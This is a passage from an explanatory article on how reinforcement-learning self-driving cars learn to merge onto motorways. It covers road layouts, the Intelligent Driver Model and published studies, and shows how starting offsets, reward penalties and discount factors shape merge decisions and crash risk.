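# How self-driving cars learn to merge among human drivers, and how the reward shapes what they learn

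## What a merge is and how a car learns one

Merging means entering a lane that other cars already occupy, most often from an entrance ramp onto a motorway. The merging driver has to yield to traffic on the main road, find a space between two cars, come close to their speed and steer in before the ramp ends. Merging is hard to automate because the outcome depends partly on other people. Wang and Chan (2018) point out in *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space* that a driver on the main road may slow down or change lane to let the merging car in, or speed up to keep it out.

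Many researchers have used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions in a simulator, gets a score for them and gradually shifts towards those that score well. A car trained this way can learn to pull out in front of a human driver, wait and follow, force its way into a small space, or never leave the ramp. The result depends on where the car starts relative to the others, how the score works and how the simulated drivers behave.

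Researchers call the self-driving car they train or test the ego car. A gap is the stretch of road between two successive cars in the lane the ego car might enter. The car at the front of the gap is the lead car, and the car at the back is the lag car. The start offset is how far along the road the ego car is ahead of or behind a human-driven car when the merge begins. On a ramp, the two cars are on different roads, so *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) projects the ego car onto the main road at the same distance from the merge point. If the ego car is 100 m from the merge point and a human-driven car is 110 m from it, the ego car starts 10 m ahead.

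### Road layouts

A taper ramp runs into the motorway at a shallow angle and narrows to nothing. In *Ramp Terminal Design*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's road manual, the desirable taper loses one foot of width for every 50 to 70 feet of length, and the driver should be within 5 mph of motorway speed by the point where the ramp lane joins the road. Simulation studies simplify this. In Lin and colleagues' simulator, the ramp touches the main road only at its end, so the self-driving car follows a fixed path to a single merge point and controls only when it arrives and how fast it is going.

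A parallel ramp adds a full lane beside the motorway, and the car may cross at any point along it. For heavy traffic, TxDOT considers a lane of at least 1,200 feet (about 370 m) desirable, with a taper at the end. On this kind of ramp the ego car has to decide where to cross as well as when, and it can skip one gap and try the next. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) sort merging problems by whether the merge point is known, and treat only those where it is.

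Human drivers merge differently on taper and parallel ramps. Reilly and colleagues (1989) associated tapers with more forced merges, which made cars behind brake or hurriedly change lane. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which reviews the study in *Chapter 8. Interchanges*, therefore sees advantages in the parallel design, particularly for ageing drivers, who have more trouble judging gaps. The National Academies' *Design Guidance for Freeway Mainline Ramp Terminals* (2012) leans towards tapers. Its field studies found that drivers on tapers merge later and closer to motorway speed, and it proposes parallel lanes mainly for ramps where dense traffic leaves drivers little choice of gap. The disagreement matters when interpreting simulation results, because a merging strategy that works at a single merge point may not be the best one on a long parallel lane.

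In an ordinary lane change, both lanes continue, so the ego car doesn't have to move over because its lane is ending. It may change lanes to overtake or to prepare for an exit.

### Possible outcomes

An attempt to merge can end in several ways:

- merge ahead: the ego car enters the lane in front of the nearest following human-driven car;
- merge behind: the ego car lets that car pass and enters after it;
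- cut in: the ego car merges ahead so closely that the human driver has to brake;
- refusal to merge: the ego car stops, waits or stays in its lane until the chance to merge is gone;
- collision.

Studies draw the borders between these outcomes differently. Lin and colleagues record a collision as soon as two cars come within 2.5 m of each other, even if they don't touch. But they count every merge without a stop or a collision as a success, however hard the cars on the main road had to brake. Their success rate therefore includes cut-ins, and a reader who wants to know how often those happened has to look for data on the lag car's braking.

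Refusal does little harm in most lane changes, because the ego car carries on behind the car it was already following, though it may miss an exit. In town a car can often stop before the main road and wait for an opening, but stopping at the end of a motorway ramp is dangerous. In Lin and colleagues' simulation, the main road has a speed limit of 29 m/s (65 mph), and the ego car can accelerate at no more than 2.6 m/s². From a standstill it needs about 11 seconds to reach the speed of the traffic, and in that time it covers some 160 m while the traffic covers 325 m. Unless the lag car brakes, the ego car needs a gap of more than 160 m behind it, or between five and six seconds. A new car appears every two seconds on average, so stopping turns a fairly easy merge into one for which the car will seldom find room. The stopped car is also an obstacle to whoever is coming up the ramp behind it.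 The National Academies report that human drivers on poorly designed ramps merge more aggressively and leave part of the lane unused, for fear of getting trapped at its end.

### One merge as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning breaks a merge into short time steps. At each step the ego car observes the traffic, picks an action and receives a reward, a number computed by the reward function. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in recent work it is nearly always a neural network. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to the end of the merge.

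In Lin and colleagues' set-up, for example, the ego car starts on the ramp, 100 m before the merge point, at a random speed between 50 and 60 mph. Ten times a second, the network receives the positions and speeds of the ego car and four cars around it on the main road, along with the ego car's own acceleration. (Human drivers merging in light traffic glance into the mirror or over the shoulder about three times, according to the National Academies.) The network outputs an acceleration between −4.5 m/s², which is hard braking, and +2.6 m/s². The simulator applies it, moves every car forward by a tenth of a second and computes the reward. Most steps bring at most a small penalty, for instance when the lag car has to brake. The large rewards and penalties come at the end of the episode: +1 if the ego car gets 100 m past the merge point, −0.5 if it stops and −1 if it collides.

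Training does not try to maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the expected sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Lin and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 and apply it ten times a second. A success five seconds away therefore counts for 0.61 of its full reward, and one ten seconds away for 0.37. This makes an earlier merge worth more than a later one, even though the reward function contains no term for time.

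At the start the network knows nothing about driving, and nobody shows it the correct action. The training program adds a little random noise to each acceleration, so that the car also tries things the current policy would not do. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the discounted sum *Q* that follows from an observation *s* and an action *a*. For the best possible policy these estimates fit together from one step to the next:

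$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here *s′* and *a′* are the next observation and the best action there. Training repeatedly adjusts the critic's estimates to bring them closer to satisfying this equation. After a crash, the estimate for the last step falls first. Over many episodes the estimates for earlier steps fall too, until the critic gives a low value to the burst of speed three seconds before the impact. Meanwhile, the policy network shifts towards accelerations to which the critic gives a high value. Early in Lin and colleagues' training, many episodes ended in a stop or a crash, but fewer did as training went on. They trained each policy for 1.5 million time steps, then tested it for as many again, or roughly 19,000 merges.

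Lin and colleagues say explicitly that going ahead or behind is an outcome of controlling the acceleration. The network never issues a command such as "merge behind". Suppose the ego car starts 10 m ahead of a human-driven car travelling at the same speed. If it holds that speed, it arrives first. If it brakes at 3 m/s² for four seconds, it loses 24 m and ends up 14 m behind, so the former lag car is now the lead car. The decision is spread over forty small outputs, and the policy can reverse it halfway through. Anything that shifts the accelerations slightly, including a small term in the reward, can therefore change whether the car merges ahead or behind.

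Some designs do separate choosing a gap from moving into it. Wang and Chan divide a merge into finding a gap, moving into it and then following the car ahead, and they train only the second step, after the gap has been selected. Their network also outputs only an acceleration, since the car steers along the centre of its lane. They hold each acceleration for several time steps, because a change that lasts a tenth of a second has almost no visible effect for the network to learn from.

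### The Intelligent Driver Model

A policy trained in simulation can only learn about the drivers it meets there. In a large share of merging studies those drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car ahead and the speed difference Δ*v*, which is positive when the car is closing in. In the simpler form now common, the formula reads:

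$$\text{acceleration} = a \;-\; a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} \;-\; a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

On an empty road, only the first two terms count. The driver starts with acceleration *a* and accelerates less as the car approaches the desired speed *v*₀. The exponent δ, usually 4, controls how late this reduction comes. The last term, for braking, compares the actual gap with a desired gap *s**, which is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, the speed multiplied by a time gap *T*, and an extra allowance for closing in on a slower car. The constant *b* is a comfortable rate of braking. The driver brakes no harder than this in ordinary situations, but much harder in an emergency.

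*Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) gives a typical car a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a minimum distance of 2 m, an acceleration of 1.4 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s². Treiber and colleagues had used about half that acceleration, so two studies with "IDM traffic" may simulate rather different drivers.

The model describes a single lane. An IDM driver reacts only to the car directly ahead and, unless the programmer adds something, doesn't make room for a car on the ramp or close the gap to keep it out. When the ego car crosses into the lane, the gap *s* suddenly drops. In an example from Kesting and colleagues, two cars travel at 80 km/h, and one changes lanes to a position 10 m in front of the other. The desired gap at that speed is about 35 m, so the formula gives a braking rate of about 16 m/s²,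 twice the 8 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues assume is the physical limit. Their simulated driver therefore brakes at that limit for a moment.

Most people would not brake that hard, because the two cars are moving at the same speed and no collision is imminent. They would lift off the accelerator or brake gently and let the gap grow. The IDM overreacts because its braking term is designed for the worst case, in which the car ahead makes an emergency stop. Kesting and colleagues' corrected model assumes that the car ahead will keep its current acceleration for the next few seconds, and in the same situation it never brakes harder than 2 m/s². When the driver behind is closing in at 30 km/h, both models correctly brake near the limit at first.

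This overreaction can have opposite effects on a merge policy, depending on the reward function. If the reward function penalises braking by the lag car, merging closely ahead of that car brings a larger penalty in IDM traffic than it would among people. If the reward function doesn't penalise that braking, the ego car learns the dangerous lesson that the driver behind will almost always brake hard enough.

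### Learning and planning

The alternative to a learned policy is planning. A planner also has a reward function, or a cost function with the sign reversed, but it doesn't learn a policy from training episodes. At each moment it predicts what the other cars will do over the next few seconds, searches for the sequence of accelerations with the highest total reward, carries out the first one and starts again. An engineer who changes a planner's reward sees the effect on the next run, whereas a learned policy must first be retrained.

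Learning shifts computation from driving to training. Lin and colleagues note that optimisation on the road can become too slow when many cars are involved, while a trained network needs very little computation to choose its next action. Planning also depends on predicting other people accurately. Hu and colleagues criticise earlier work in which the planner assumed that it knew how the other driver would respond. They argue that overconfidence in its model of that driver can make the car aggressive. The objection is reasonable, but a policy trained against a single kind of simulated driver has a similar assumption built into its weights, where it is harder to find.

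Studies of planners and of learned policies can both show how a reward shapes a merge, but odd behavior is harder to trace to its cause in a learned policy. When a planner does something odd, the cause is usually the reward, the prediction or a search that didn't look far enough ahead. With a learned policy, the cause may also be the training. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may settle on a different, suboptimal policy each time they run it, so a difference between two trained cars may not come from the difference between their rewards.

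## How the starting position decides who goes first

An ego car can merge ahead of or behind a human driver only if it can reach the right place in time. Suppose the ego car is on the ramp, 100 m from the merge point, travelling at 25 m/s. It has the limits that Lin and colleagues used, accelerating at no more than 2.6 m/s² and braking at no more than 4.5 m/s². A human-driven car on the main road is 5 m further back, travelling at a steady 28 m/s.

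The human is faster and reaches the merge point after 3.75 seconds. If the ego car holds its speed, it is still 6 m short of the merge point at that moment, so it starts in front and arrives second. To arrive at some other time *T*, from a distance *d* and a starting speed *v*, it needs a constant acceleration of

$$a = \frac{2(d - vT)}{T^2}$$

The table gives this acceleration for arriving one second before or after the human, from three starting positions. The speeds are the same in each.

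| Starting position | Human arrives after | To arrive 1 s earlier | To arrive 1 s later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m to go, human 5 m further back | 3.75 s | +8.3 m/s² | −1.7 m/s² |
| 100 m to go, human 40 m further back | 5.0 s | 0 | −2.8 m/s² |
| 30 m to go, human 2 m further back | 1.1 s | impossible | −10.3 m/s² |

If the human is 5 m behind, the ego car would need more than three times its maximum acceleration to merge a full second ahead. Accelerating at its limit, it would reach the merge point at 34 m/s, only a third of a second before the human and with about 5 m between the cars. Merging behind takes only gentle braking, but the ego car then arrives at 17 m/s in traffic moving at 28 m/s. If it instead braked at its limit for 1.7 seconds and then accelerated at its limit for another 3 seconds, it would arrive just as soon as with gentle braking and at 25 m/s, but the ride would be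 much rougher.

When the human driver is 40 m back, the ego car can merge ahead by doing nothing or merge behind by braking moderately. Since both are possible, the reward function can influence which one a trained car learns.

When the ego car has 30 m left before the merge and the human is 2 m behind, the ego car can't make enough room by braking or accelerating. If it brakes at its limit, it arrives 0.2 seconds after the human, with little more than a metre between the bumpers. If it accelerates at its limit, the two cars arrive together. It can't stop before the merge either, because that would take 69 m, so only the human can make room.

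The ego car's options disappear quickly because the distance it can gain or lose, compared with holding its speed, grows with the square of the time available. In four seconds, it can gain 21 m or lose 36 m, but in one second it can gain only 1.3 m or lose 2.3 m. The car can brake harder than it can accelerate, so when it is level with a human driver, it can drop back more easily than it can get in front.

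### Lin and colleagues' merging car

The car that Lin and colleagues trained merged ahead in more than 80% of its test episodes, though on physics alone one might expect it to merge behind fairly often.

They built their ramp in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a traffic simulator. The cars on the main road follow the IDM in a single lane, so they can't move over to make room. Each has its own desired speed, between 80% and 120% of the 29 m/s limit. They normally brake at up to 4.5 m/s², and at up to 9 m/s² in an emergency. They respond to the ego car only once it enters the small junction area where the ramp meets the road, so the ego car can affect who arrives first only through its own acceleration.

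The policy network can in principle calculate the start offsets from the positions and speeds it receives, and then do the sums in the example above. If the ego car detects fewer than two cars ahead or behind within 200 m, the simulator adds an imaginary car at the edge of that range, travelling at the speed limit. Lin and colleagues chose this cautious assumption because a real car might be just out of range. They left the other cars' accelerations, which sensors measure poorly, out of the network's inputs.

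Besides the large rewards and penalties at the end of an episode, the reward function contains three small penalties that can apply at each step:

$$r_m = -0.015\left(|w| + \frac{|\bar v - v|}{5}\right), \qquad r_b = -0.015\,\frac{|a_{\text{lag}}|}{4.5}, \qquad r_j = -w_j\,\frac{|j|}{3}$$

The midway penalty *r*ₘ applies only after the merge point. It depends on *w*, which is 0 when the ego car is halfway between the lead car and the lag car and 1 when it has no distance left to one of them. It also grows as the ego car's speed *v* departs from the other two cars' average speed, *v̄*. The penalty *r*_b applies when the lag car brakes. The last penalty depends on the ego car's jerk *j*, the rate at which its acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Lin and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty, *w*ⱼ, from 0 to 0.015.

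These penalties can add up to a noticeable part of the final reward. Suppose the ego car merges 30 m behind the lead car and 10 m ahead of the lag car, so that *w* is 0.5. At 27 m/s, it needs 37 steps to cover the next 100 m. If it never evens out these two distances, it loses 0.28 before discounting. If the lag car brakes at 4.5 m/s² for one second, the ego car loses another 0.15. But it still receives more than half of the full reward of 1, even though it forced the human driver to brake hard.

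Lin and colleagues counted a merge as "ahead" if the ego car entered in front of the first following car, which is the nearest car behind the ego car's projected position. The ego car was therefore already in front of that car when the episode began. In the 80% of merges counted as "ahead", it kept its place in the order rather than overtaking human drivers, as Lin and colleagues point out.

The ego car usually had to accelerate to stay ahead of the following car. It starts at about 25 m/s on average, while the main-road cars travel at around 29 m/s. If it held its speed over the 100 m to the merge point, it would fall back about 18 m relative to them. If it accelerated at its limit until it matched their speed, it would fall back only about 4 m. Successive cars are nearly 60 m apart on average, so in most episodes the following car probably started far enough back for the ego car to merge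 ahead of it. In denser traffic, the same reward function might well produce far fewer merges ahead.

Lin and colleagues give three reasons why merging ahead earned more reward. It generally involved less jerk, it took less time, and it helped the car avoid the penalty for stopping. The jerk penalty can't be the main reason, because the share of merges ahead hardly changed across all jerk weights, including zero. Time is more plausible, because dropping behind another car usually takes longer than going first, and with their discount factor, finishing one second later reduces the final reward by almost 10%.

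They also plotted three individual episodes:

- In the first episode, the ego car started a little behind the lead car and slightly slower than it. It held a fairly constant speed and merged ahead of the following car. The jerk weight was zero.
- In the second episode, it started a little ahead of the following car and slightly slower than it. It braked substantially, let that car pass and merged behind. The jerk weight was 0.00075.
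- In the third episode, it again started a little ahead of the following car and slightly slower. It braked, but not enough, and ran into the back of the car that had just passed it. The jerk weight was 0.015.

The episodes fit the worked example, since the ego car gave way when a faster car was close behind and went first when there was more room. They illustrate how the start offset can affect who goes first, but they don't measure its effect, because they come from three policies trained with different rewards and Lin and colleagues describe the offsets only in words.

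### Jerk and collisions

The third episode comes from a larger experiment in which Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each jerk weight. With no jerk penalty, the ego car never collided, but its average jerk was 5.68 m/s³, nearly twice the 3 m/s³ they treat as the comfort limit. With a weight of 0.00075, it still never collided, and its average jerk fell 73% to 1.52 m/s³. As the weight increased further, collisions became more frequent and the ride became only slightly smoother.

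The form of the penalty helps explain the collisions. It is proportional to jerk, which is change in acceleration divided by time, so the total penalty over an episode depends on how much the ego car's acceleration changes, however gradually or abruptly. At the highest weight, each change of 1 m/s² adds a penalty of 0.05. Braking at 4.5 m/s² to let someone pass and then releasing the brake adds 0.45, almost half the penalty for a collision. At a weight of 0.00075, the same manoeuvre adds about 0.02. The small penalty suppresses needless switching between accelerator and brake, but the large one also discourages the braking a car needs to merge behind another.

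The jerk penalty is more dangerous from some starting positions than from others. A car with 40 m of clear road behind it can merge smoothly by holding its speed. A car with a faster driver just behind it has to brake and then recover, and the penalty applies to both. This difference is hard to see in an average collision rate because most episodes start with plenty of room.

### Two cars at the same speed

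*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Autonomous Driving Highway On-Ramp Merge* (Schester, 2023) tests the effect of the start offset with two simulated cars on a taper ramp. In every run, both cars were 5 m long and started at 31.29 m/s (70 mph). The ego car began between 20 m behind the other car and 20 m ahead of it, and the other car began between 10 and 100 m from the merge point. The cars could accelerate at 4 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². They could not go slower than 20 m/s, so refusing to merge was impossible.

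The car on the main road either held its speed, picked a new random acceleration every tenth of a second, or followed a second network that learned to avoid collisions. The random driver is easier to deal with than it sounds because its accelerations, which lie between −5 and +4 m/s², largely cancel out and the car slows only slightly. None of the three drivers deliberately closed the gap.

The ego car received a reward of 1,000 for a merge and a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision. At every step, it also received a penalty equal to the size of its acceleration or braking. The network driving the other car received a penalty of only 100,000 for a collision, because the merging driver normally has to yield. The reward function had no term for which car went first or for the other driver's braking. Any gap at the merge point, however small, counted as a success, and the episode ended there.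 Lin and colleagues kept their cars driving for another 100 m, so a merge that Schester counted as a success could have ended as a collision in Lin and colleagues' simulator.

Training produced a simple rule. The ego car braked if it started 1 m or more behind the other car, and almost always accelerated if it started level or ahead. It did this even when it had no need to. When it started 20 m ahead, with the other car 100 m from the merge point, it still accelerated at an average of 3.8 m/s². When it started 20 m behind, it braked at nearly 5 m/s² throughout. Against a driver at constant speed, it would have scored slightly better by doing nothing. It probably didn't learn to do so because a few points for smooth driving are negligible next to a penalty of a million.

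Schester compared the trained car with ideal control by working out, for each combination of start offset and distance, whether the hardest possible acceleration or braking would have avoided a collision. When the other car held a constant speed, a collision was unavoidable in 24 of 170 combinations, and the trained car collided in 26. When both cars reacted to each other, a collision was unavoidable in 15 combinations, and the trained cars collided in 16.

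The most dangerous place to start was slightly ahead of the other car. With 40 m to go, the cars reach the merge point in a little over a second. A car that starts level has to drop back 5 m, its own length, and full braking is just enough. A car that starts 1 m ahead has to gain another 4 m or drop back 6 m, and it can't do either in time. The trained car had learned to accelerate from a level start. With 40 m and with 50 m to go, this wasn't enough and it collided, although ideal control would have avoided both collisions by braking.

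Starting close together makes merging harder to learn, as well as physically harder. In an earlier version of the simulator, Schester stored the value of each situation in a table instead of a neural network. With 100 m to go, ideal control avoids every collision. The table-based cars, averaged over many training settings, still collided in 27% of tests from a level start, compared with 1% when they started 20 m ahead or behind.

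### Adding more traffic

When a car brakes to let another pass, a third car may be following the second. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schester and Ortiz, 2024) extended the simulation to two cars on the main road. A "full scene" then added a second merging car in front of the ego car and a continuing stream of traffic. The reward was meant to be the same, but the paper reverses the dissertation's penalties for at-fault and no-fault collisions. The dissertation bases its choice on the merging driver's duty to yield, so the reversal is probably a mistake.

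Comparing the trained cars with ideal control takes some care. The paper's table of ideal control covers only start offsets up to 4 m. Its darker cells mark collisions that happen even if both drivers do their best, and its lighter cells mark collisions that happen only if the other car holds its speed. The dissertation lists these two cases separately. The results for the trained cars average over different kinds of drivers and different gaps between the main-road cars. In the three-car scene, the drivers were an equal mix of constant, random and reacting, while the full-scene results leave out the reacting drivers.

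The next table gives the share of tests that ended in a collision with 40 m to go.

| Ego car starts | Ideal control, other car holds its speed | Ideal control by both cars | Trained car, three-car scene | Trained car, full scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m behind | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 m behind | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| level | 0% | 0% | 20% | 11% |
| 1 m ahead | 100% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| 2 m ahead | 100% | 0% | 15% | 92% |
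| 3 m ahead | 0% | 0% | 6% | 29% |
| 4 m ahead | 0% | 0% | 2% | 60% |

From 1 m ahead in the three-car scene, the trained car has a better result than ideal control only because a third of the other drivers in its tests reacted. The 100% figure for ideal control assumes that the other driver never does. The comparison is fairer from a level start, where the trained car collided in a fifth of tests that ideal control would have passed.

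Schester describes the trained cars as nearly ideal. This is fair for the three-car scene, where the car had no collisions with 60 m or more to go, but harder to accept for the full scene. There, the ego car collided in 60% of tests from each of two starting positions, 4 m ahead with 40 m to go and 3 m ahead with 50 m to go, although two-car ideal control avoids a collision from both. A car that starts ahead normally accelerates, and the second merging car may have been in the way. Schester reports that most of the difficulty came from the tightest traffic, with only 5 m between the main-road cars, and that results were close to ideal with gaps of 15 m or more. At 70 mph a car covers 5 m in 0.16 seconds, and a study of following distances that Schester cites found that fewer than 3% of drivers stay less than half a second behind the car in front.

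One failure doesn't fit this explanation. The full-scene car collided in half of its tests when it started 20 m behind with 100 m to go, which should be among the easiest situations. Schester traces this to the tests with a generous 25 m gap and calls it an edge case. Schester also saved many networks during training and chose the ones in these tables because they did best on this same set of tests, so other networks from the same training would score worse.

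Schester calls the distance to the merge point the ramp length and notes that the three-car policy works on ramps far shorter than the 256 m that US guidance recommends. The tables are more informative as a measure of how late the ego car can decide. A car on a 250 m ramp that is still level with another car at the same speed when it has 40 m to go is in the same difficulty as a car that starts there. In the three-car scene, the safe limit is 60 m, which a car at 70 mph covers in less than two seconds.

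All these tests began with every car at the same speed. This matters because, in the worked example, a 5 m lead became a 6 m deficit when the other car was 3 m/s faster. Schester lists different starting speeds as future work. Until someone tests them, the tables give little evidence about ramps where merging cars arrive slower than the traffic.

### When both drivers choose at once

Ideal control still assumes that the ego car knows what the other driver will do. According to Schester's dissertation, earlier work on two cars showed that collision-free control is theoretically impossible when the cars neither communicate nor coordinate. The dissertation explains the argument with a small board game in which each car moves forward one, two or three squares at a time, and both can reach the merge square in a single move. If the cars take turns, the second to move can always avoid the first,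 but if they move at the same time, both may pick the same square.

The risk of a collision falls the further one car starts behind the other. If the cars begin side by side and each picks one of its three moves at random, three of the nine combinations put them on the same square, so the probability of a collision is 33%. If one car begins a square further back, only two combinations do so, and the probability is 22%. The car behind can also remove the risk by moving only one square. This leads to the same rule that the trained car later learned, that the car in front accelerates and the car behind brakes.

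Schester also describes merging as the game of chicken. Each driver either keeps the same speed or changes it. Keeping speed is worth 1 if the other driver gives way, and 0 if neither does. Changing speed is worth *a* to one driver and *b* to the other, where both values lie between 0 and 1 and a lower value means a more aggressive driver. The game has two stable outcomes in which one driver goes and the other yields, but nothing in it determines which driver does which. If both choose at random, in proportions that leave neither with a reason to change, the probability that neither yields is

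$$P = (1-a)(1-b)$$

The risk is 1% when *a* and *b* are both 0.9, and 25% when both are 0.5. These figures probably understate the danger, because the game counts it as safe when both drivers change speed. But two drivers who brake equally hard stay side by side, so Schester expects more collisions between drivers with the same style.

The word "impossible" overstates the result. The board game shows that two cars can collide when they are close together and choose blindly, but not that they must collide on a real ramp, where drivers see each other's movements within a fraction of a second and can adjust. Drivers also share conventions. The merging driver has to yield, and most people let a car go first if it is clearly in front. A starting offset of 20 m can settle the order without communication if both drivers interpret it the same way. An offset of 1 m is too small, because one driver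 may think the cars are level while the other thinks he is ahead.

### Switching gaps in congested traffic

In slow, dense traffic, the ego car is close to several cars and may have three gaps within reach. In *Freeway Merging in Congested Traffic based on Multipolicy Decision Making*, Nishi, Doshi and Prokhorov (2017) built a car that compares the gaps explicitly. They first trained a policy for merging into one given gap, using recordings of real traffic and a model of how the ego car responds to its controls, so training didn't require crashes.

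Four numbers describe the situation: the distance and speed difference between the lead car and the lag car, and the same two measurements between the lead car and the ego car. The penalty is zero when the ego car is exactly midway in the gap and the speeds match. When the ego car is a quarter of the way from either end, the penalty is about 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Outside the gap, the maximum is ten times higher. Accelerating and braking add a separate penalty. Training also produces an estimate of the average penalty that will follow from any situation.

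To choose a gap, the ego car calculates this estimate for the gap beside it, the one ahead and the one behind, and picks the gap with the lowest estimate. The same trained network works for all three because only the four numbers differ. The car can repeat the comparison as the traffic moves. In one example, it set out to merge behind another car, then switched to the gap in front of that car and merged there. Nishi and colleagues explain that the two cars' speeds were so different that merging behind would have required hard braking. As in the worked example, the better choice depended on the speed difference as well as the car's position relative to the gap.

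The recordings came from Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, where cameras on a building filmed 45 minutes of traffic around the evening rush hour. Nishi and colleagues extracted 637 merges by human drivers and labelled the gaps so that the middle one was always the gap the human had chosen. Their car merged successfully in 92% of cases, more often than when the same policy had to use the human's gap every time, and its average cost was about the same.

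Nishi and colleagues call this result comparable to human decision making, but the comparison covers only the choice of gap. The human drivers in the recordings completed all 637 merges, whereas the trained car failed in roughly 50. It failed mostly when the lag car accelerated hard to close the gap or the lead car braked hard. In both cases, a gap that looked suitable at the start became too small while the ego car was moving towards it, which is hard to predict from the four numbers.

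Recorded traffic also makes it hard to tell how often this would happen on the road. Schester ran the table-based policy against 1,246 recorded cars from the same motorway, with all other traffic removed, and found collisions in about 1% of tests. An earlier controller by other researchers had collided in about 7%. Schester warns against reading much into the difference, since the tests placed the cars differently and recorded cars never react. A recorded driver who slowed down did so for the person who was actually merging. If the ego car chooses a different gap or arrives a second later, the recorded driver may make room in the wrong place or close a gap that a driver able to react might have left open.

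## Pricing a crash, a stop and a delay

When the starting position leaves the ego car a choice, training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. How much risk that policy takes depends on the discount factor and on the relative sizes of the reward for a merge and the penalties for a collision and a stop.

### When stopping beats trying

Lin and colleagues give a reward of +1 for a merge, −1 for a collision and −0.5 for a stop. Suppose the ego car can reach only one gap and must either try for it or stop. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise ends in a collision, its average reward is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. This is more than −0.5 whenever *q* is above 25%. If we ignore discounting, a policy that maximised this reward would enter a gap even if it crashed there almost three times out of four.

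The threshold is so low because a stop costs half as much as a collision. If stopping cost nothing, the car should try only when it had a better than even chance. If a stop cost 1, as much as a collision, the car should try however poor its chances. In general, with a reward *S* for success, a collision penalty of size *C* and a value *B* for stopping, the break-even probability is

$$q^* = \frac{B + C}{S + C}$$

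Multiplying all three numbers by ten changes nothing, since only their ratios matter.

The penalties are much larger in the three-car scene that Schester describes. A merge earns 1,000 and an at-fault collision is penalized 100,000. If not merging earns zero, the car should try only when its chance of success is above 99%. With the penalty of 1,000,000 from Schester's dissertation, the threshold rises to 99.9%. The small penalty for accelerating and braking barely changes these thresholds.

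### Discounting as impatience

The ego car can usually wait for a better gap instead of choosing between a risky merge and no merge at all, so the discount factor matters. With Lin and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a guaranteed safe merge five seconds later is worth 0.605 now. Merging at once, with probability *q* of success, is worth 2*q* − 1. This is higher whenever *q* exceeds about 80%, so the best policy under this reward would accept almost a one-in-five chance of a crash to save five seconds.

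The same comparison works for any delay. If the safe merge comes *n* time steps later, the greatest crash probability worth accepting is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{S\,(1-\gamma^{n})}{S + C}$$

The table applies this formula to both reward functions. The middle column shows what would happen if Lin and colleagues' policy chose an action only five times a second, with everything else the same.

| Time saved by merging now | Lin and colleagues' rewards | Same rewards, five steps a second | Schester's rewards |
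|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.8% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 s | 19.8% | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 s | 31.7% | 19.8% | 1.0% |

If the discount factor stays at 0.99 per step, halving the number of steps per second roughly halves the risk worth taking to avoid a short delay. Readers therefore need to know the length of the time step, as well as the discount factor, to judge how much risk a car will take to save time.

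Schester's discount factor is 0.9 for each tenth of a second, so only about half a percent of a reward's value remains after five seconds. This gives the car a very strong incentive to merge early. But even if a later merge were worth nothing, the table shows that the car should accept at most a 1% risk of collision, because the collision penalty is a hundred times the reward for merging.

The heavy discounting also favors delaying corrections. An average training episode in the three-car scene lasted about 50 steps, or five seconds. At the start of such an episode, the 1,000 points for merging are worth about 5. The car loses 4 points for each step it accelerates at the limit of 4 m/s², so two steps lose more than the merge will add. Accelerating this hard for all five seconds loses about 40 points after discounting, while a collision at the end loses about 515. The early acceleration therefore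 raises the expected score only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 8 percentage points. Otherwise the car scores better by correcting later, when there may be less room to do so.

Discounting can also make a car more cautious. In Lin and colleagues' simulation, a car that starts at 25 m/s needs at least 5.6 seconds to stop, by which time the penalty of 0.5 for stopping has shrunk to 0.28. A collision at the merge point happens after about four seconds, when its discounted penalty is 0.67. The reward for success comes 100 m beyond the merge point, after some 7.5 seconds, and is discounted to 0.47. With these values, the car should try to merge when its chance of success is above 34%, compared with 25% without discounting.

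These thresholds describe the reward functions, not how the trained cars drove. At low jerk weights, Lin and colleagues' car never collided in tests and seldom stopped. It could usually merge safely by adjusting its speed a little, so it had nothing to gain from taking a 20% risk. Schester's cars also didn't put off their corrections, even with 100 m to go. A break-even probability matters when the ego car runs out of safe options, as it may in dense traffic or near the end of a ramp.

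### Penalties for waiting

If the reward penalizes collisions heavily but doesn't penalize delay, a policy can do well by never merging. To prevent this, many designers add a penalty for time spent on the ramp. Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, penalize time spent on a parallel merging lane 80 m long. Their policy chooses five times a second whether to speed up, slow down, change lane to the left or right, or carry on as before. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms, for collisions, speed, time on the merging lane, distance to the car ahead and lane changes. It has no bonus for completing a merge.

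The waiting term applies at every step that the ego car spends on the merging lane:

$$r_m = -\exp\left(-\frac{(x-L)^2}{10L}\right)$$

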